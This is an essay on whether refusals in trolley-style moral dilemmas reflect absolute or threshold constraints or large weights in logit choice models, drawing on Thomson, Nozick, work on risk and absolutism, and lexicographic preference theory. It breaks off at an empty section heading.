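# Moral Rules or Weighted Trade-offs? What Choices in Moral Dilemmas Reveal

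## Dilemmas, constraints and weighted choice: the basic ideas

A moral dilemma, as psychologists use the term, is a short story that ends in a choice between two bad outcomes, usually with lives on both sides. Researchers have presented such stories to students, paid volunteers and millions of visitors to a single website, and fitted mathematical models to the answers. Most of these models give each consideration a weight, add up the weights for each option, and predict that people will tend to choose the option with the better total. Moral philosophers have long described another way of deciding, which rules out doing certain things to a person even for a good result.

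Suppose someone could save five people by killing one, and refuses. There are at least three possible explanations. She may think such a killing is wrong whatever the benefit, even if it would save a million lives. She may think it is wrong unless it saves enough lives, and five is too few. Or she may follow no rule and count killing as so bad that saving five lives does not make up for it. A researcher who has asked her only about saving five people cannot tell which explanation is right.

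### The switch and the footbridge

The best-known dilemmas come from a story about a runaway trolley that the philosopher Philippa Foot told in 1967. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave two versions that researchers still use. In the switch case, a trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to shove a very heavy man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him but save the five. Thomson thought it was permissible for the bystander to turn the trolley, but everyone she had asked about the footbridge case said the shove would not be permissible.

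One person dies in place of five in both cases, so a count of deaths cannot explain the difference. Thomson's explanation was about rights. Shoving a man off a bridge infringes a right of his even if the trolley then misses him, whereas turning a trolley onto a track does not by itself infringe anyone's rights. (A rival explanation, the doctrine of double effect, turns on whether the death is a means of saving the five or a side effect.)

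People in larger samples disagree more than Thomson's acquaintances did. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 people, who saw each case and the question "What should the man in blue do?" Averaged over countries, 81% chose the sacrifice at the switch and 51% on the footbridge. These percentages call for some caution because the respondents were volunteers on a website. Of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves, three quarters were men and three quarters were under 32. The finding that more people choose the sacrifice at the switch than on the footbridge seems much more reliable. It held in every country in the sample, and a review of the field, *Beyond Trolleyology*, reports that Bago and colleagues found it in all 45 countries they studied.

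Since the same people answered both questions, a gap of 30 points means that at least 30% of them, on average, would have the man turn the trolley but not push. These people accept an action that kills in one case, so if they follow a rule, it is about how one may kill. A model that leaves out the manner of killing cannot capture that rule.

### Constraints and the views that compete with them

*Consequentialism* is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. The standard test case is a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. A consequentialist must say that the surgeon should do so if the killing has no other important effects (*Deontological Ethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007).

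A *constraint*, or side constraint, is a moral limit on what one may do to someone, even when breaking it would produce a better outcome. Most people think the surgeon is bound by one. In *Deontological ethics*, McNaughton and Rawling (2011) reserve the word for limits that do not come from special relationships, so a parent's duty to put her own child first does not count.

A constraint against killing is different from a strong dislike of killing. Rawling's *Deontology* illustrates the difference with a case in which killing one innocent person is the only way to stop other people from murdering several. A consequentialist who regards killings as terrible wants as few of them as possible, and so may have to kill the one person. Someone who accepts a constraint against killing must not kill that person, even though more killings will follow.

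An *absolute constraint* is one that no amount of good can override. McNaughton and Rawling's example is the traditional Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes norms of this kind as having "absolute force and not merely great weight". Choice data would have to reveal almost exactly this distinction.

*Threshold deontology* is the view that one may break a constraint only when the good at stake passes some level. Deontology is the wider family of theories on which some acts can be wrong despite the good they do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the threshold lies between two lives and a thousand, one may torture an innocent person to save a thousand others but not to save two. Philosophers usually have catastrophes in mind, but the definition doesn't require a high threshold. In *Trolley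 Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues describe a person who would allow killing one to save five but not killing one to save two. A consequentialist would allow both and an absolutist neither, but a threshold between two and five accounts for her answers.

*Strict priority*, or lexicographic order, ranks concerns the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Imagine a person whose first concern is not to shove anyone to their death and whose second is that as few people as possible die. On the footbridge she refuses to shove, whether that would save five people or a million, because the first concern settles the matter. At the switch neither option involves a shove, so she counts deaths and turns the trolley. Thomson's slogan that rights trump utilities, which she took from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin,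 has something of this structure, since the lowest trump beats the highest card of any other suit. But she made an exception for the bystander at the switch, who she thought may turn the trolley even though she suspected that doing so infringes a right of the one worker.

In the footbridge case, strict priority and an absolute constraint give the same answer, but they differ when every option breaks the rule. If the person must shove either one man or two, an absolute constraint against shoving rules out both options and leaves her no permissible choice. Under strict priority, the options tie on the first concern, so she chooses by the number of deaths and shoves one.

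Philosophers devised these categories to classify theories, and few people hold a moral theory. Conway, in *What Do Moral Dilemmas Tell Us?*, calls it a non sequitur to conclude that people who reject a sacrifice must endorse deontological philosophy. Some reject it because harming someone repels them, and some are reluctant to take any action, whatever the consequences. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, likewise thinks it misleading to read ordinary answers as utilitarian or deontological. Both are right that an answer to a dilemma doesn't show that someone holds a theory, but researchers can still find out whether a person would refuse a trade-off however large the benefit, even if she has never heard of deontology.

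### What a dilemma dataset records

Each record in a dilemma dataset, such as that of the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars, describes the options and the respondent's answer. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical Moral Machine session as thirteen scenarios with two possible outcomes each. The website stores who is in the car and who is on the road, whether the pedestrians are crossing on a red light, which outcome the visitor chose, how many seconds the choice took and roughly where the visitor was. Kim and colleagues then turn each outcome into a list of counts, which are the *features* of that option. For example, an old man and an old woman each add one to the number of elderly people the outcome would save.

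Some researchers ask for a rating instead of a choice. Nelkin and colleagues asked people to rate, from −5 to 5, how confident they were that someone should carry out a plan.

Neither format includes the person's reason, and people can give the same answer for very different reasons. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn describes an experiment in which participants could let two volunteers receive a real, painful electric shock or redirect it to a third. One participant gave a reason that sounds like a constraint: "I won't actively cause harm to anyone". Another said that fate had decided who sat where and that they did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim. A dataset of choices would record "no intervention" for anyone who acted on either reason.

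The wording of the question also matters. Thomson asked what is *permissible*. Some of the people she talked to thought that one may turn the trolley but need not, and someone with that view can consistently call the act permissible and decline to do it. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) found the opposite mismatch when they asked 240 students two questions about each dilemma, "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" The probability of favouring the sacrifice was 0.43 for the first question and 0.51 for the second, so on some dilemmas students said they would do what they had just called unacceptable.

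Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, cite earlier work that found a wider gap, with 85% of people saying they would act and 65.1% thinking it permissible. When Jiang and Harvey asked English and Chinese participants how many people out of a hundred would find the sacrifice acceptable, the gap reversed. Participants rated other people's acceptance higher than their own likelihood of acting.

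This matters for anyone looking for constraints, because a constraint concerns what one may do. Someone who says "I would push him, and it would be wrong" accepts the constraint but expects to break it. Someone who could not bring herself to push, but sees nothing wrong in pushing, does not accept the constraint. Researchers who ask only what people would do will misclassify both, counting the first as rejecting the constraint and the second as accepting it.

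### The weighted model

The usual way to turn such records into a description of someone's values is to give each option a total:

$$V = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the amount of feature $i$ in the option, such as the number of people who die, and $w_i$ is its weight. Kim and colleagues use this form for the Moral Machine. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) start with a sum over the characters on each side of the road, then add terms to it for moral principles, such as a penalty on saving a group if the car has to swerve to do it.

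People do not always choose the option with the higher total, so the model also needs a rule that turns totals into probabilities. The common one is the *logit choice rule*:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(V_A - V_B))}$$

When A and B have equal totals, the chance of choosing A is one half. That chance rises smoothly towards one as A's advantage grows, and falls towards zero, without reaching it, as A's total drops further below B's.

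Suppose each death counts −1 and pushing a person counts −6. On the footbridge, pushing leads to one death and one push, for a total of −7, while standing by leads to five deaths, for a total of −5. The difference is −2, so the rule gives a probability of pushing of $1/(1 + e^2)$, or about 0.12. At the switch nobody is pushed, so the totals are −1 for turning the trolley and −5 for standing by, and the probability of turning it is about 0.98. With these two weights, the model reproduces the typical pattern of a person who turns the trolley but will not push.

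Now keep the weights and change the number of people on the track.

| People on the track | Total for pushing | Total for standing by | Probability of pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −7 | −5 | 0.12 |
| 7 | −7 | −7 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −7 | −10 | 0.95 |
| 20 | −7 | −20 | above 0.99 |

A *weight* is how much a consideration counts relative to others. In this example, pushing the man counts as much as six deaths, so the model predicts that the person will probably push once the lives saved count for more than that. Raising the weight to a thousand deaths only increases the number of lives needed. Agrawal and colleagues ask whether people who refuse to push a man to save five workers would still refuse if it would save a million. If each death keeps its weight, saving enough lives will outweigh any finite weight on pushing, but no number will outweigh an absolute constraint.

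The size of a weight also depends on how consistent the person is. If both weights are doubled, to −2 and −12, the turning point stays at seven people, but the probability of pushing to save five drops from 0.12 to 0.02. The ratio between the weights gives the rate of exchange, and their overall size shows how reliably the person sticks to it. A large weight on its own could therefore mean either that the person gives that factor more importance than the other or that they choose more consistently.

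The remaining unpredictability is the *noise* in the rule, and the formula doesn't specify its source. One source is people who answer differently on different occasions. The preprint *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that about a third of participants in the shock experiment switched when they faced the same choice again, most of them because they wanted to spread the pain fairly. In a model with no feature for who had already suffered, these fairness-based switches would count as noise.

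Noise can also hide differences between people. Suppose a hundred respondents consider the footbridge case with five people on the track. Eighty-eight of them would never push anyone for any number of lives, and twelve would push to save even two. A researcher who pools their answers sees 12% pushing and, if each death counts −1, gets a weight of −6 on pushing, as in the example above. The pooled model then predicts that about 95 of the hundred will push when there are ten people on the track, but only the same twelve will.

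When people refuse to trade one life for several, are they observing a constraint, either absolute or with a threshold, or are they weighing a trade-off in which no benefit offered so far has been large enough? And do weights averaged over a whole population misrepresent the people in it?

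## Absolute and threshold constraints in moral philosophy

To tell whether a person who refuses a trade is observing a constraint, one needs a sharper account of what a constraint is. The standard one comes from the American political philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, pointed out that a moral theory can take rights seriously in two quite different ways. It can make respect for rights a goal and tell people to minimise the total amount of rights violation in society, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights". Or it can treat rights as side constraints on what each person may do. If $G$ measures how well an act serves the agent's goals, and $A_C$ is the set of available acts that violate no constraint, the agent chooses

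$$\max_{a \in A_C} G(a)$$

The constraint removes options before any comparison begins. It isn't part of $G$, so no amount of $G$ can make up for breaking it.

In Nozick's example, a mob enraged by a crime is about to burn part of a town and kill people there. Punishing a man known to be innocent would calm the mob. Someone who wants as few rights violations as possible should punish him, because one violation would prevent many. Someone who treats rights as side constraints would not consider punishing him an option.

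### Why not minimise killings?

A constraint against killing forbids killing one person even to stop several murders. Many people find this paradoxical, because if killing is so bad, it seems there should be less of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* traces the paradox to two assumptions that Nozick rejected: that acts are wrong because their results are bad, and that bad results for different people add up to a larger bad.

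Nozick's reason was that people lead separate lives. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, so the same person suffers and benefits. When one man dies for five others, he gains nothing, and "his is the only life he has". Nozick concluded that talk of an overall social good hides that some people are using another.

Nozick's argument has gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that a utilitarian need not believe in any social entity that feels the gain. She can hold that it is rational to minimise harm, whoever suffers it, and that the dentist's patient is the special case involving only one person. Nozick also needs to show that strangers wrong a person by imposing a sacrifice on him, which doesn't follow from his having no duty to make it. Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*,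 objects that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". This matters for thresholds because the separateness of persons could be a good reason to resist most trades between lives without being a reason to resist all of them.

### Where a constraint gives way

The case for threshold constraints, which give way when enough is at stake, comes from catastrophes. If one murder would prevent a million murders, an absolutist has to let the million die. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook, 2017) defends thresholds and collects some suggested levels. Thomas Nagel offered the deaths of fifty innocent people as an example of an evil large enough to override the ban on murder. Michael Moore, writing about interrogators who might torture an innocent person, set the level so high that almost no real decision would reach it. Below that level, he wrote, the ban operates "as absolutely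 as absolutism". Cook adds that the level should vary with the constraint, so that one may lie to save a few people but not murder to save them.

Nozick says in a footnote that he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether side constraints give way to avert "catastrophic moral horror." Yet one of his comparisons counts against thresholds. He says that a borrowed tool is still a tool even if its owner forbids a certain use unless the gain exceeds a set amount. By the same reasoning, a person whom others may kill to save fifty lives, but not forty-nine, is still available for their use.

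Cook also considers an objection from Anthony Ellis that it is arbitrary to set a threshold at fifty rather than forty or seventy. The reply is that philosophers can locate thresholds by "democratic appeal to people's commonsense moral intuitions". If so, surveys of moral dilemmas would be evidence about where the thresholds lie. But Cook also holds that a view with low thresholds doesn't deserve to be called deontology, and the public may not choose high ones. Nelkin and colleagues suspect that ordinary people's thresholds are far lower than the catastrophes philosophers have in mind.

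Larry Alexander raised a different worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on deontological ethics describes. Suppose the threshold is fifty lives, so an agent may not kill a bystander to save forty-nine people in danger. If he drags one more person into danger, he may then kill the bystander to save all fifty, including the person he dragged in. A defender can refuse to count dangers that the agent created for this purpose, but killing the bystander would still become permissible if the fiftieth person wandered into danger on his own.

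How troubling this is depends on whether a constraint keeps its force once the threshold is passed. Moore compared a constraint to a dam that water spills over when it rises above the top. An overflowing dam still holds back the water below its rim, and a constraint might likewise stay in force while something outweighs it. Suppose the threshold is fifty lives and sixty people are in danger. Killing a bystander would save all sixty, and a slower rescue that harms nobody would save fifty-five. If the constraint lapses at the threshold, only the number of deaths counts, and the agent should kill, because killing results in one death and the slower rescue in five. If the constraint keeps its force, the five extra lives saved must justify the killing, and five is far below the threshold.

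This version also weakens Alexander's case somewhat. The reasons against killing are slightly stronger than the reasons for it when forty-nine people are in danger, and slightly weaker when fifty-one are. One more person changes the verdict only because the opposing reasons were already nearly equal in strength, as in any close decision.

However, a constraint that stays in force even when it is outweighed looks a good deal like a weight equal to fifty deaths. Saul Smilansky, whose objection Cook also discusses, thinks that someone who lets large enough consequences override a constraint is a pluralist and should stop calling herself a deontologist. Cook answers that a ratio of fifty to one still gives the constraint clear primacy. That answer may settle what to call the view, but it implies that the view differs less from a weighted model than the terminology suggests.

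### The problem of risk

Absolute constraints have no thresholds, so they avoid the problems thresholds raise, but they have trouble with uncertainty. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. If it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, how likely must his innocence be before it is wrong to shoot?

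Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that absolute constraints have no good way to handle risk. If a constraint forbids any act that has some chance of breaking it, then it forbids driving to work, which might kill someone, and nearly everything else. If it forbids only acts that are certain to break it, then it hardly ever applies, because hardly anything is certain.

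The natural compromise is a limit, say 5%. Below the limit, a large enough benefit can justify the risk, and above it nothing can. Now take two acts, each with a 4% chance of killing an innocent person and each with enormous benefits. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the acts kills is

$$1 - 0.96^2 = 0.0784$$

or 7.84%. Each act passes, whether or not the agent performs the other, but performing both breaks the limit. Huemer thinks this violates an obvious principle, that two rights don't make a wrong.

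Small risks of violating a constraint add up with repetition. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach imagines a society that runs a 0.1% risk each week of causing the torture of a child. The cumulative risk passes 5% in the fifty-second week. Huemer's example is criminal justice. Elizabeth Anscombe held that one may never knowingly punish an innocent person. If each conviction has an independent 1% chance of being mistaken, the chance that at least one of a thousand convictions punishes an innocent person is 99.996%. A constraint that forbids only risks above a threshold could therefore allow a judge to convict each defendant but forbid a legislator to set up the courts.

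Nozick had already raised this difficulty. He asked how small a chance of harm violates someone's rights, and saw no principled way for a theory of natural rights to draw the line. He noted that any probability cutoff other than 0 or 1 will look arbitrary. So absolutists avoid having to justify a threshold number of lives, such as fifty rather than forty, but they do have to justify a threshold probability, such as 5% rather than 4%.

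### Replies on behalf of absolutists

If the two 4% risks fall on different people, an absolutist can reply that rights belong to individuals and that neither person faces a risk above 4%. This seems to me the natural reply for anyone who accepts Nozick's point that people lead separate lives, but it fails when the risk falls on the same child every week.

Another reply uses the doctrine of double effect. If the absolute ban covers only harm that an agent intends, zero tolerance becomes workable, because people usually know what they intend. A pilot may be unsure whether his bombs will kill civilians but sure that he isn't aiming at any. Huemer doubts that people can be certain even of their own intentions. His more serious objection is that an agent can intend to harm someone without knowing whether that person is innocent. Anyone aiming at Jackson and Smith's skier is in this position,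 so the absolutist must still say how likely the skier's innocence must be for the ban to apply.

Lee-Stronach proves that a fixed limit on the riskiness of an act leads to the contradiction whenever a series of acts must get the same verdict as the acts in it. Some defenders of constraints, including Seth Lazar and Sergio Tenenbaum, avoid the contradiction by denying that the verdicts must match. Lee-Stronach prefers to give up the fixed limit, and shows that two other rules avoid the problem.

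Strict priority can be applied to risk by choosing the option with the least expected wrongdoing and considering the good only to break ties. Martin Smith (2025) shows the appeal of this rule with an example in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. A patient will die unless he takes one of three drugs, which carry a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of a fatal reaction. If a death counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it is infinitely bad too, so the three drugs are equally bad and the doctor may pick any of them. Under strict priority, the doctor must pick the safest. But exact ties in risk are rare, so the good an act does would almost never matter. Someone who followed the rule could not drive to the pharmacy to buy a friend painkillers if staying at home was even slightly safer for others.

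The other rule, which Lazar and Lee-Stronach explored in 2019, limits how much good can count against a wrong. Suppose a killing counts −100, and the value of rescuing people approaches 5, without reaching it, as the number rescued grows. Then no rescue can justify an act that is certain to kill. A 4% chance of killing counts −4, so a rescue worth 4.9 justifies it. Two such acts together count −8, which no rescue can outweigh. The rule avoids Huemer's paradox, which requires acts that are each permissible whether or not the agent performs the other. Here, after the first act, the second adds less than 0.1 of value but counts −4, so it is no longer permissible.

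It is hard to accept that the second group counts for almost nothing because the agent has already saved the first. Lee-Stronach replies that the value of doing good depends on not doing wrong, so benefits gained by torturing a child have little or no moral value. This reply is persuasive when the torture is certain, but less persuasive when there is a 96% chance that no wrong will happen.

Martin Smith proposes ignoring negligible risks, and defines "negligible" by how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. Combining abnormal outcomes doesn't make them normal, even though their probabilities add up. One odd consequence is that the risk from a gun with a million chambers and one bullet is not negligible, because the gun could fire without anything abnormal happening, while an ordinary drive with the same chance of killing someone might carry a negligible risk. In *Probability,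 Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) applies a similar distinction between abnormality and improbability to the right not to have others impose risks on us.

### What each view predicts

These disagreements matter for choice data because the views predict different answers as the numbers and probabilities change. The table assumes that researchers ask whether it is permissible to kill one person to save others, and it uses the threshold and risk limit above.

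| View | Killing is certain; the number saved rises | The chance of killing falls |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism that counts only deaths | Permissible from two lives upward | Permissible whenever the act lowers expected deaths |
| Threshold of fifty lives | Impermissible below fifty, permissible from fifty upward | Depends on how the threshold treats risk |
| Absolute constraint, no risk allowed | Impermissible at every number | Impermissible until the chance is zero |
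| Absolute constraint, 5% risk limit | Impermissible at every number | Below 5%, permissible if the benefit is large enough |
| Absolute constraint, ceiling on benefits | Impermissible at every number | Larger benefits justify larger risks, up to a maximum |
| Strict priority | Impermissible at every number | Only the option with the lowest chance of killing is permissible |

A person who refuses at every number of lives offered may have either an absolute constraint or a very high threshold. Varying the probability helps distinguish the two, because someone with an absolute constraint and a risk limit should change her answer at that limit, and above it no number of lives should persuade her.

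Threshold views are harder to test this way. Nelkin and colleagues point out that their defenders have said little about risk. One could multiply lives by probabilities. A threshold of fifty would then permit a 10% chance of killing one person to save five, and halving the risk would have the same effect as doubling the number saved. Defenders also rarely say whether the threshold is a ratio or a difference. A ratio threshold gives the same answer for killing one to save two, ten to save twenty and a hundred to save two hundred, whereas a difference threshold could permit only the larger trades, because the net gain rises from one life to a hundred. Nelkin and colleagues favour the ratio because the largest of these trades looks like a hundred separate trades of one life for two.

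How the people in danger would die also matters. If murderers threaten them, someone who wants to minimise killings should accept one killing to prevent two, as would someone who counts only deaths. Nozick's side constraint forbids that killing. If a disease threatens them instead, someone who thinks killings are much worse than other deaths may also refuse to kill, and her refusal would look the same as that of someone who follows the constraint.

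Finally, researchers could present the two 4% risks separately to some people and as a single plan to others. People who apply a fixed 5% limit to each choice they are shown should accept each act and reject the plan.

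## When choices can tell a rule from a large weight

A person deciding whom a self-driving car should spare might give humans strict priority over pets. She saves the side with more humans, and counts pets only when both sides have the same number of humans. Another person might count each human as 6 and each pet as 1, and save the side with the higher total. If no side ever has more than five characters, these two people will agree about every case, because one extra human adds 6 to a side and pets can add at most 5 to the other.

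Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, proved exactly when weights can imitate strict priority. Their subject was how people choose computers, but the theorem covers any features that come in steps. List the features from most to least important, and let $w_k$ be the weight of feature $x_k$. The weighted total reproduces strict priority if, and only if, for every feature $k$,

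$$w_k \times (\text{smallest step in } x_k) > \sum_{j>k} w_j \times (\text{largest difference in } x_j)$$

The smallest possible advantage on a feature must outweigh the largest possible disadvantage on all the less important features combined. The smallest possible advantage in the number of humans is one, and the largest possible disadvantage in the number of pets is five, so a human must count more than five times as much as a pet.

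Comparing clock times works the same way. To find the later of two times, one can compare the hours, then the minutes, then the seconds, or convert both times into seconds, using weights of 3,600, 60 and 1, and compare the totals. The two methods always agree, because the minutes and seconds never add up to a full hour.

A weight of 6 would produce the same choices as a weight of 60 or six million, so Kohli and Jedidi warn against reading such weights in the usual way, as amounts of value. Someone with the rule would not trade a human for even sixty pets, so "a human is worth six pets" is true only of someone who weighs.

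Larger groups would distinguish between these two people, because seven pets outweigh a human who counts as 6. But a weight of 8 would still fit the rule-follower's answers. If the largest group contains $N$ pets, her choices can rule out every weight below $N$ but none above it. They can rule out every finite weight only if $N$ has no limit.

### Unbounded numbers and the continuity axiom

That argument assumes that each additional pet counts as much as the one before. If each counts for less, as rescues do under a ceiling on benefits, the pets' total value may never reach that of one human, and a finite weight then leads to the same choices as strict priority, however many pets there are. As Smith says, such a model has a drawback when the smaller harms fall on people, because it values some people's wellbeing more than others'.

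Choices involving risk can distinguish strict priority from a weighted model with a ceiling, even though raising the numbers without limit cannot. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. One of its assumptions, the *continuity axiom*, is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

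Let A be the outcome in which a human and a pet both survive, B the outcome in which only the human survives, and C the outcome in which only the pet does. With weights of 6 and 1, these are worth 7, 6 and 1. A gamble with a five-sixths chance of A and a one-sixth chance of C is worth

$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 7+\tfrac{1}{6}\times 1=6$$

which is the value of B. The person who weighs will therefore risk the human's life for the pet's sake whenever the risk is below one in six. For a human weight of $w$, the limit is $1/w$. Even someone who counts a human as a million pets will run a risk of one in two million.

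Strict priority breaks the axiom because no probability makes the gamble and B equally good. Any chance of C makes the gamble worse than B, and with no chance of C the gamble is A, which is better than B.

A researcher who fits finite weights and extends them to risky choices has therefore assumed continuity, so the fitted weights are not evidence for it. Smith doubts that every defensible ranking must satisfy continuity, since many people would refuse to risk a severe harm for a minor benefit, however unlikely the harm. A counterargument is that strict priority forbids everyday risks like the drive to the pharmacy.

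Without the axiom, each outcome can still be given a list of numbers, and the lists can be compared entry by entry, as in a dictionary. But such a list can't in general be reduced to a single number. Kohli and Jedidi cite a result, known at least since Gérard Debreu's work in 1954, that no function can represent strict priority between two features if each can take any real value. Every value of the more important feature would need its own stretch of the number line, and there isn't room for that many. This problem can arise with probabilities of death, which vary continuously, but not with counts of deaths, which are whole numbers.

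### Three thresholds written as weights

Threshold views turn out to be even closer to weighted models. Suppose that acting kills $K$ people and saves $S$ others. A weighted model can count each killing as $a$ deaths and add a flat penalty of $b$ deaths for killing anyone at all. Acting is then worth $-(aK+b)$ and standing by is worth $-S$. If ties go to acting, the model recommends acting when

$$S \geq aK+b$$

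Setting $a=t$ and $b=0$ gives $S/K \geq t$, a threshold on the *saving ratio* (the number of people saved divided by the number killed). Setting $a=1$ and $b=d$ gives $S-K \geq d$, a threshold on the difference. Letting either $a$ or $b$ grow without limit gives an absolute constraint, since no finite $S$ is large enough.

In the footbridge example, pushing counted as six deaths on top of the man's own, so the turning point came at seven people. Because only one man is pushed, we can't tell whether the six is added once or for each person killed. The two readings give different turning points when the action would kill more than one person.

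| Number killed | Number to save under a ratio threshold of 7 | Number to save under a difference threshold of 6 | Absolute constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | No number is enough |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | No number is enough |
| 10 | 70 | 16 | No number is enough |
| 100 | 700 | 106 | No number is enough |

These equivalences are exact for a choice between two options whose outcomes are certain. A person with a ratio threshold of fifty and a person who counts each killing as fifty deaths will answer every such question the same way.

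People's beliefs may not follow either straight line. In *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina defend constraints that give way when enough is at stake. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, questions whether mathematical threshold functions are the right way to think about such limits. If killing ten innocent people is acceptable only if it saves at least ten thousand, the required ratio is 1,000. That ratio would forbid an atomic bombing that killed ten million people and saved the whole human race of seven billion, because seven billion is only 700 times ten million. A difference threshold permits the bombing but fails in another case. If killing ten to save ten thousand is just acceptable, the required difference is 9,990, so killing ten million people to save 10,009,990 others would be acceptable too.

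### What fitting does to a consistent rule-follower

If the person with the rule faces twenty choices between one human and five pets, they save the human every time. With weights of 6 for a human and 1 for a pet, the logit choice rule gives each of these answers a probability of 0.73, and all twenty together a probability of about 0.002. Doubling both weights raises these probabilities to 0.88 and 0.08. Multiplying the original weights by ten raises the probability of all twenty answers to 0.999. Scaling up the weights always improves the fit, so there is no best fit, and a program that searches for one will keep raising the weights until it reaches an arbitrary stopping point.

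Weights that grow without limit show that a person chooses consistently, whether she follows a rule or weighs trade-offs. They appear even for someone who weighs humans against pets at three to one, as long as she never makes a mistake. The ratio of the weights can distinguish the two. If the weigher sometimes gives up a human for enough pets, her answers set both an upper and a lower bound on the ratio, while a rule-follower's answers set only a lower bound.

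Bayesian models avoid infinite estimates by starting from a *prior*, a distribution of how plausible different weights are before anyone has answered. Suppose a person chooses between saving one human and one pet thirteen times and always saves the human. With a bell-shaped prior for the human's advantage in weight, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable advantage is about 1.8, and the model predicts that this person will save the human 86% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10, the figures are 5.5 and 99.6%. The difference comes entirely from the prior, since the answers are the same. If the researcher estimates the prior from other respondents, this person's estimate will move towards theirs.

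Noise adds a further ambiguity, because larger weights and less noise have the same effect on predicted choices in the logit rule. The OECD explains that researchers cannot estimate the scale of the noise separately from the weights and usually set it to one. The ratio between two weights doesn't depend on that setting, but researchers can't determine the ratio from a rule-follower's answers.

Some noise may come from questions that force a choice. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person forced to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational, since she may pick at random and reverse her choice the next time. A logit model would give her small weights, as if she cared little about either option.

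Other fitting methods distort rules differently. Kohli and Jedidi simulated people who followed a strict priority order with occasional errors, then applied a standard method for estimating weights from rankings. In most cases, the method gave a weight of zero to every feature but one, so a person with several ranked concerns appeared to have only one.

A test of rules against weights on real people's preferences among computers found that two thirds of the people fitted some kind of strict ordering, but only one in five fitted the ordinary dictionary kind. Many moved back and forth between features. One put Dell computers above all others, then considered price, then returned to the brand and preferred Compaq to an unknown maker. *Establishing the relevance of noncompensatory choice algorithms from stated choice surveys* found less support for rules. It reanalysed a Dutch travel survey and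 found that weighted sums, with extra weight on losses, explained most choices, while none of the many rules considered explained more than a marginal share. For the two thirds in the computer data, a rule was an adequate and simpler description, but they may still have been weighing, because a suitable set of weights can reproduce any strict ordering of the computers.

### Is a rewritten constraint still a constraint?

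Moral philosophers have a parallel dispute. To *consequentialize* a theory is to rewrite it as a form of consequentialism that gives the same verdicts. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe: take whatever the theory treats as relevant and build it into the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad outcome. If the ban is absolute, the broken promise gets a "lexically prior negative weight". Brown calls two theories *deontically equivalent* when they agree on whether each act is right or wrong.

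A constraint against killing can't be represented by a penalty on all killings, because minimizing that penalty could mean killing one person to stop two murders. The penalty has to apply to the agent's own killings. Suppose Ann must choose between an outcome in which only she kills and one in which only Ben kills. Under the constraint, she must choose the second. If Ben faces the same choice, he must choose the first. No single ranking of the two outcomes can produce both choices, so each agent needs a separate ranking.

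Brown thinks this gives up the central idea of consequentialism, that there is a single good everyone should maximise. A defender might reply that two runners share the goal of winning, even though only one of them can win. Brown answers that such a theory never determines one shared ranking. How an outcome for Ann compares with an outcome for Ben affects nobody's choice, so changing that comparison leaves the verdicts the same.

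In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore accepts agent-relative rankings of outcomes and argues that they accommodate constraints more plausibly than side constraints do. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* (2022) rejects the choice between the two camps and defends an agent-neutral consequentialism that leaves room for constraints by assessing outcomes from a first-person point of view.

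A model might match all of a person's verdicts and still miss her reasons for them. *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* raises this worry about decision theory in general, and Smith gives a version of it for strict priority. Someone might think that enough headaches are worse in total than a death, and still think it wrong to kill to prevent them. A model that treats the death as worse than all the headaches combined would predict her choice but misrepresent how bad she thinks the headaches are.

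Choice data cannot settle that disagreement, because the competing theories imply the same choices. Choices in cases where one killing would prevent two murders can still show whose killings count. Asking whether each option is permissible can reveal another difference. When every option breaks an absolute ban, a forced choice still records a preference, but a person asked about each option separately could call them all wrong. Brown points out that consequentialism cannot imply that every option is wrong, because a complete ranking of finitely many options always has at least one option at the top.

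### Designs that could separate the readings

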